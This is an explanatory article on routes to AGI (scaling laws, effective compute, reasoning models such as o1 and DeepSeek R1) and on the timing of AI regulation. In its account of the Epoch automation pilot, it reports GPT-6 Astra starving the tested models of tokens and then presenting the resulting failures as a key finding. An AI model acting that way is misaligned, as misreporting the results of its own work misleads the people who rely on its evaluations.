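# Technical routes to artificial general intelligence and the timing of regulation

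## What general-purpose AI means and why the timing of law is hard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, an AGI could draft a contract, debug a program, plan an experiment and learn a new job much as a capable employee does. Researchers have proposed several *routes* to AGI, including larger versions of today's language models, AI that does AI research, machines that learn from video, copies of the brain, and combinations of these. Nobody knows which route will work or when, but governments still have to decide when to make laws.

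### How a model gets its abilities

Almost every system in this debate is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. In *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, engineers feed the network enormous amounts of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives an error of 4.6. The training program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ·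 ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and doing that well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

Pretraining rewards the likely continuation, which is not always the correct or useful one. *Reinforcement learning* works on whole attempts. The model tries a task, such as writing a proof or a piece of software, and a person, a test program or another model scores the result. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. One score may cover thousands of tokens, so each attempt carries little information, but the model can reach solutions that nobody has written down. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for one of the strongest models of 2026, OpenAI credits years of research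 in both methods.

*Inference* is running a finished model to answer a question or do a task. This normally leaves the weights unchanged. A model can still use what someone typed an hour ago, because that text remains part of its input.

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Training compute* is the total used to make a model, and *inference compute* is what the model uses each time it runs. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time.

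### Competing definitions

The term AGI goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it from 2001. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Because work has a price, economists could in principle measure progress towards AGI under this definition. But *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once people use it. A machine that could do most jobs might therefore never qualify as AGI under OpenAI's definition if laws or cautious employers kept it from doing them.

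A cruder, economic definition of AGI appeared in the dealings between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), leaked documents set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Microsoft's rights did not extend to OpenAI's AGI, so declaring AGI would have had contractual consequences. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold rewards delay and vagueness even when nothing technical has changed. A law whose duties began at "AGI" would give developers a similar reason to avoid the word.

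Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, defined AGI by levels rather than a single threshold. After reviewing nine earlier definitions, they chose to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, whether it is conscious, or whether anyone has deployed it. The system must be able to learn new tasks, but it does not need physical skills. A general system is "Emerging" if it equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks. It is "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and superhuman when it outperforms everyone. Each task's comparison group includes only people who have the skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of literate adults. Morris and colleagues rated the 2023 chatbots Emerging and placed no system at a higher general level. They think Competent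 best matches most existing definitions of AGI, and it is roughly what people mean by the term when they do not specify. The scale does not set which tasks to test, so a grader could move a model up or down a level by choosing different ones.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of ability tests. Ten broad abilities are worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 points is AGI.

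| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero scores for memory storage arise largely because a model's weights stay fixed during inference, so it cannot retain what it has processed. Developers work around this by giving models very long inputs, such as an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness, and they expect it to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

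The 57 is an average, so it can hide a very low score in one area. A system could reach 90 with no lasting memory, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero. The equal weights are also a choice, as they acknowledge, and different people grading by hand may arrive at different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definition, praises this one for its precise comparison group and the long history of test construction behind it, but calls for disclosure of the choices that the theory does not settle: how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them, and where to put the pass mark.

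### The claim that AGI is already here

In early 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already are AGI. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they reasoned that no human is perfect, knows everything or can do every cognitive task, yet we credit humans with general intelligence, so it is unfair to ask more of a machine. People also judge each other's intelligence from behaviour, and the comment sorts the behavioural evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test, where judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human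 achieves either. The four scholars argued that the models had passed the first two tiers and that the third was never a fair requirement.

The replies dispute different steps of the argument. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say the comment has changed the meaning of the term without saying so. It used to mean robust competence in unfamiliar situations. They add that benchmarks can be gamed and that very different processes can produce similar outputs. They cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts. This is a good example because a score based on agreement would miss the failure. Their treatment of mathematics has aged less well. They attributed the models'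 early successes on open problems to fast recombination of known techniques, and said some of the problems were merely obscure. By the time GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, it had helped to solve long-standing problems, according to OpenAI.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating human minds and AI as comparable black boxes. We know a language model's mechanism, statistical optimisation of next-token prediction, and he thinks this is enough to explain its behaviour without appealing to intelligence. But knowing the training procedure explains less than he claims, because it does not tell anyone in advance which problems a model will solve. A complete neuroscience would presumably also supply a mechanism for human thought, and no one would conclude from it that humans are not intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can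 Do Without Thought*, challenges the underlying premise, functionalism, which holds that what a system does makes it intelligent.

Whether a model really thinks matters less to a regulator than to a philosopher, because a model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous to the company either way. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, run a cyber campaign against critical infrastructure, or do all of AI research without people. A law that applies only once AGI exists could miss all of them.

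### How far the definition moves the date

The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality alone is enough for AGI. On that view, AGI arrived that year at the latest. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar claim about GPT-4. Chen and colleagues announced AGI's arrival in early 2026. Greg Brockman of OpenAI waited until the launch of GPT-6 Astra to say that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. In November the business-school professor Ethan Mollick tried the next leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and judged it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Hendrycks and colleagues had written in October 2025 that a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. The definition in OpenAI's charter would be met later still, since Morris and colleagues match it to Virtuoso,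 two levels above Competent.

The dates already span more than three years, and the latest date is still unknown. None of this spread comes from disagreement about the technology. Two forecasters could agree on every future test score and still give dates years apart.

### What the best systems do in late 2026

AI systems have little room left to improve on tests with clear answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles; and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Less than a year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had named the ARC-AGI challenge as one of the barriers to AGI.

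Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on ordinary office tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round tested six models on 11 tasks, and that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard either. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

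In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), AI models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything calling for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so small a token budget that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one.

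Epoch is one small organisation grading by its own taste. It had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the scores down. Still, Hong and colleagues have a point when they call a task scored at 65% a failure, because a person has to find and repair the other third. Economic effects may therefore come in jumps, as one task after another reaches the point where nobody needs to check the work.

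### Two old problems for lawmakers

In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his point about young technologies: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built their work and institutions around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. The paper also discusses thalidomide, which left more than 10,000 babies with severe malformations before the United States required rigorous clinical trials. It stresses that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless; he favoured governance that adapts as evidence comes in.

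The *pacing problem* is that legal institutions change more slowly than technology does. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to work by Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses. The problem is easy to confuse with Collingridge's point, but the remedies differ. Passing laws fast enough would solve the pacing problem, but legislators would still not know in a technology's early years what to put in them.

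AGI makes both worse, partly because law needs terms that a court can apply, and *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) observes that AGI has no such definition. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that a vague promise with a distant date is nearly impossible to check, so it can keep attracting investment while making regulation look obsolete. That may well describe some of the fundraising, but it does not account for the test results, and a legislator who dismissed the whole subject as hype would be gambling that those results are misleading.

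### Three decisions with different clocks

"When should we regulate?" runs together at least three decisions, and the dilemma does not press equally on all of them.

*Gathering information* means testing models, collecting incident reports and finding out what developers are building. It is easy to start early and easy to stop, and it is the only one of the three that directly reduces the ignorance in Collingridge's early stage. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, existing tests cover only part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people, which makes it harder for policymakers to write effective rules.

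Building institutions is slow because an agency needs technical staff, laboratories, legal powers and some practice in using them, and it cannot acquire these quickly once it discovers that it needs them. Doker, drawing on the legal scholar Tobias Mahler, treats the years before AGI as the best time to develop strategies and gain experience, since time, money and expertise may all be lacking afterwards. Starting early also carries a risk, because regulators who depend on the industry for knowledge and future jobs can come to serve it, a pattern Carvão and colleagues describe in their review of regulatory theory.

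Mistakes do the most harm when a law imposes binding duties, with penalties for breaking them. Detailed rules for a young technology can lock early assumptions into law. An early rule also needs a measurable proxy for danger, such as a set amount of training compute. If the proxy is wrong, harmless projects bear compliance costs while dangerous ones escape regulation. Waiting avoids that error but risks imposing the duty only after the harm has occurred.

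These measures overlap in practice. A government has to compel an unwilling company to hand over test results, so even gathering information may require a binding duty, though a light one. Still, someone can consistently want testing now, a government agency soon, and heavy duties later or never. People arguing over whether it is "too early" to regulate AI often overlook that possibility.

How to space the three steps depends on which technical route leads to general-purpose AI and when it arrives, and nobody knows either. A larger training run needs data centres that are hard to hide, while a better learning method might be a few pages of code, so the route determines what a regulator could notice and which stand-in would work. Doker notes that predictions of the date have ranged from a few years to centuries. A government with twenty years could gather information, then build an agency,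 then legislate, but if it had only two years it would have to do all three at once.

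## Larger training runs: the GPT series and its successors

The most direct route to AGI is to scale up what has already worked, with a bigger network, more text and more computing power. OpenAI took this route from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and its rivals followed. The strong claim for this route is that a large enough model, trained on enough data, would be an AGI without any other advance.

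Supporters of larger training runs often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put the argument in terms of search in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. If learning is a search through possible models, and planning is a search through possible futures, then more computing power allows more search and therefore more intelligence. They add that brute-force search fails on almost every real problem, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. Even the most favorable version of the argument therefore requires continued improvements in methods as well as bigger machines.

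### The scaling law

Companies could plan around this route because its returns are unusually regular. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. *N* is the number of parameters (another name for the weights), and *D* is the number of tokens the model is trained on. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for the network's limited size, and the third is the penalty for the limited amount of training text. *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants determined by experiment. The published values of *α*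 and *β* are 0.34 and 0.28, so halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text.

Training a model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

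With a fixed computing budget, a larger network must be trained on less text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had suggested spending most of any budget increase on size, so that a tenfold increase would mean 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

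The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. In the formula, its size penalty is about 0.06 and its data penalty 0.25, so OpenAI had built a network far too large for its training text. The rule minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that will run its model billions of times often prefers a smaller one trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because each answer costs less to produce.

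In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the constants by reading 240 data points off the colours in one of the original graphs. The published formula fitted those points badly. The original team had rounded the constants too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer, which one of the lead authors later confirmed. The corrected constants support the practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The original ones implied about 70, which contradicted the team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the rule also holds despite discrepancies of up to 15.2% in the figures for the models' sizes.

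### What ten times the computing buys

Suppose a developer has a compute budget of 10^25 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, *D* = 20*N*, so the budget equals 120*N*², which gives about 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. A budget ten times larger gives about 913 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

| | Published in 2022 | Re-estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
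| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| **Loss at 10^25 FLOP** | **1.85** | **1.91** |
| **Loss at 10^26 FLOP** | **1.80** | **1.88** |

Ten times the computing lowers the loss by 0.05 with the old constants and by 0.03 with the new ones. These are small fractions of the total loss because most of it is *E*, which no model can remove. The removable part falls by roughly 30% in both columns. The removable loss left at 10^25 FLOP is 0.16 in the first column and 0.09 in the second, a difference larger than the effect of the extra computing.

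A small fall in average loss can also hide a large improvement on a few tokens. Both models easily predict most tokens, such as the last word of a common phrase. The digit after an equals sign is hard to predict unless the model has learned something like arithmetic. Such tokens are rare, so a model can learn the skill while its average loss barely changes.

Long tasks magnify the effect, because one bad step can ruin the whole task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Researchers have argued for years over whether large models gain "emergent" abilities suddenly, and Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent jumps may come from how the tests are scored. If the 50-step task is graded pass or fail, the success rate jumps even when accuracy per step improves smoothly. The jump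 still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, or who would be harmed if it were.

The scaling law predicts very well that the next model will be better at predicting text, but it does not predict whether that model will be an AGI. Nobody has a reliable formula for the loss at which a model will be able to audit a company or design a virus, and this is a serious gap in the case for scaling.

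### Effective compute

The scaling law holds methods fixed, but methods also improve. *Effective compute* accounts for this by treating an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations as a doubling of computing power. Genewein and colleagues break its growth into three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Together, these two factors roughly match the fourfold annual growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, mostly through many small changes. Effective compute therefore grows by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or about 11-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

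The algorithmic factor is the least certain of these. The threefold figure comes from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computing was needed to match a 2012 system. A later estimate across many benchmarks is about sixfold, which would raise total growth to more than 22-fold a year. After three years, the higher estimate gives eight times as much effective compute as the lower one.

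There may be no single multiplier, because the same improvement can help a large model more than a small one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculated that moving from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Experiments on small models can therefore misstate the gain at the frontier.

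### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

By the 6*ND* rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its successors became much more capable as training compute grew. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. This improvement is often cited as evidence for scaling, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training compute, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

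Later models can be compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so the models don't all need to be tested on the same ones. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) 162 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162.5. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The trend had pointed to 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the top of the range.

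These results rule out a general stall, but they are weaker evidence that scale alone drives progress. The index rose 6 points a year for ordinary models and has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Training compute had been growing steadily, at about fourfold a year, since long before that date, so the new training method explains the sudden change of pace better than scale does.

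Google provides clearer evidence that size helps, though the evidence is still ambiguous. In July 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the next generation needed much larger base models and that Gemini 4 was in training, according to IT之家's *谷歌CEO皮查伊证实Gemini 4已投入训练，有望年底发布* (2026). In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. Gemini 4 Argon came out in October, and two weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as 黄 reported in *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* (2026).

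Google has given more than one explanation for this recovery. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from AI itself. Google DeepMind credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing and to organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. But at the end of November, the head of DeepMind attributed Gemini's gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The two explanations could both be true, since AI systems that do research also need computing. Neither statement is accompanied by an experiment that trains the same model with and without the extra computing, so the evidence that computing caused the recovery is suggestive at best.

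One model that beats the trend may also be weak evidence about how the next will perform. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered why Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, beat the trend earlier in 2026. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. In the second case the gain would be real but would come at the expense of later gains, because the company could not keep making increases that large.

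### GPT-4.5 and the sceptics

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It charged developers 30 times as much for input as for GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model would not top the benchmarks. Many reviewers found the improvement too small for the price and took this as a sign that scaling had reached its limit. OpenAI withdrew the model from its service for developers within five months.

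GPT-4.5 scored 138 on the index, against 129 for GPT-4o. That was about two points above the trend line for models of its kind, though Epoch AI fitted the line partly to GPT-4.5 itself. The scores suggest that larger scale had delivered roughly the usual gain. But o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, had reached 143 two months earlier, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 within seven weeks. Buyers had little reason to pay for a larger model when other methods gave as much or more. Google's return to larger base models in 2026 suggests that size becomes worth paying for again once those methods are added.

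Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the leading promoters of scaling, raised a deeper objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. With budgets already so large, he doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform what models could do, and he expected a return to research. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. They need far more examples, and they can excel on a test yet do badly on similar work outside it.

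Over the past year the index has risen at least as fast as before, without the plateau that many readers took him to predict. His point about generalisation has held up better. The leading models' weaker results on Epoch's office tasks suggest that benchmarks miss something that matters at work. More scale might still give models what they lack, but the past year's results cannot show whether it would, because the labs changed their methods and budgets at the same time.

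Most researchers in one survey shared his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025, and 76% of its 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These were opinions, and researchers in the field have a record of underestimating their own models, so mathematical and coding results since then should lower confidence in any specific ceiling that respondents had in mind. But "current approaches" have also changed. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often built on reinforcement learning, have begun to use more computing than pretraining. A sceptic of 2025 could therefore accept every result of 2026 and say that the labs succeeded by changing the approach. Genewein and colleagues still describe a fairly broad consensus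 that today's methods are insufficient, which is striking given how much their company has invested in them. They list lasting memory and continued learning among the missing parts.

### Text, power, chips and money

Human-written text is the training input that developers cannot easily buy more of. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a hundredfold rise in computing requires ten times the text, so a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens and one of 10^29 needs about 580 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock was around 300 trillion tokens. Citing their work, Genewein and colleagues expect high-quality text to run out later this decade. Developers can filter text more carefully, add images and video, or train on material that models generate, although training on generated material can degrade today's systems. They can also let models learn from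 their own attempts in simulations and software. Progress at the frontier has been faster since late 2024, so the shortage of text has not yet slowed it, and may never do so if these substitutes keep working.

Chips and electricity also limit the size of training runs. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips finish 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need a million chips for the same time, drawing roughly 1.4 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the gain is much smaller than the growth in demand for computation.

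Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projected that on current trends the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computing as the largest models of 2025. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook expects electricity use by all data centres only to double between 2025 and 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, and warns of delays in grid connections and shortages of memory and chip packaging. Both projections can be right only if chips become much more efficient and the largest runs take a much larger share of the total. Sites are already a constraint. Epoch's researchers, in posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, expect no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, until the second half of 2027. They expect a return to trend by early 2028.

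Money may limit the growth of training runs sooner than electricity does. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and plans to invest $195–205 billion over the year, according to 黄. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, was negative for the second consecutive quarter, and its shares fell by as much as 10% after hours on the day Carbon topped the ranking. If annual investment of $200 billion grew 2.5-fold each year, it would pass $3 trillion in 2029, about six times Alphabet's current annual revenue. The growth in spending has to slow unless AI revenue grows enormously. Epoch AI thinks such revenue is possible if AI automates a significant share of work, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Even with flat budgets, better hardware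 and algorithms would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year on the DeepMind estimates, though progress would then depend much more on research than on construction.

### What a regulator could see

Of all the routes, this one gives the earliest physical warning. A very large run needs buildings, grid connections and chip orders, which a regulator could trace a year or more before training starts, and Epoch already tracks individual sites from outside government. A building shows its owner's capacity but not how it is used, since the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run experiments. Regulators would need reports or inspections to find out which. Better algorithms also weaken any rule with a fixed compute threshold, including the 10^25 FLOP line in European law. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP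 in 2026 will take about 4 × 10^23 in 2029, little more than GPT-3 used in 2020. A fixed threshold could therefore cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but miss everyone who reached it later with less computing. Lowering the threshold each year would keep those developers covered, but would also cover a growing number of harmless models.

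## Reasoning models: more training by trial and more computing at use

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Researchers call such systems *reasoning models* and the working a *chain of thought*. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. The full o1, which OpenAI had tested but not yet released, solved 74%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, and reports that accuracy rose steadily both with more of that training and with more computing each time the model ran. This gave developers two ways to improve a model besides a larger pretraining run.

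OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought from users and gave few details of the training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights, and explained how it had made the model. *Nature* published an account that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). By then, other researchers were using the same methods to improve existing models and trying to extend them beyond mathematics and code, as Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

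### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, V3 Base, and first built an experimental version called R1-Zero without showing it any human examples of reasoning. In each training step, the model made 16 separate attempts at each of 32 questions. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming questions it ran the submitted code against prepared tests. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The model also received a separate reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

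The training program then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here *r_i* is the score of attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts in the group (16 for R1-Zero), and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. *A_i* is the group-relative *advantage*. The program adjusts the weights to make an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty grows as the model moves away from an earlier copy of itself.

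Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Other results give other pushes:

| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
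| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, but the model learns nothing from questions it always or never answers correctly. The group average also replaces the second neural network that an older method, PPO, needs, so training takes less computing.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. The model began to check earlier steps and start again with another method, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Guo and colleagues describe this reasoning as having emerged by itself, which is mostly fair, but they also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy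 jumped at that point.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, ordinary training on a wider range of text, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would probably prefer. The AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, so rewards for checkable answers had already supplied nearly all of the mathematical skill. Those rewards had done much less to make the model pleasant to use as a chatbot, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 24.7% to 87.6% with the added training.

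### Buying better answers

A finished model can use its inference compute on one long chain of thought, on many attempts at once, or on a team of agents. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 300 billion parameters uses roughly 2 × 10^16 FLOP on a chain of thought of 30,000 tokens, 60 times as much as on a 500-token reply. If training took 10^25 FLOP, users would have to request more than 500 million answers with that much reasoning to match it.

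Making many attempts at each problem improved o1's results but took much more computing. Taking the most common answer out of 64 raised its AIME score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. The hard part is knowing which attempt to keep. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The model could already write medal-winning programs, but the system could not reliably identify them. The system wrote many candidate programs and picked 50, which earned 213 points, whereas picking at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

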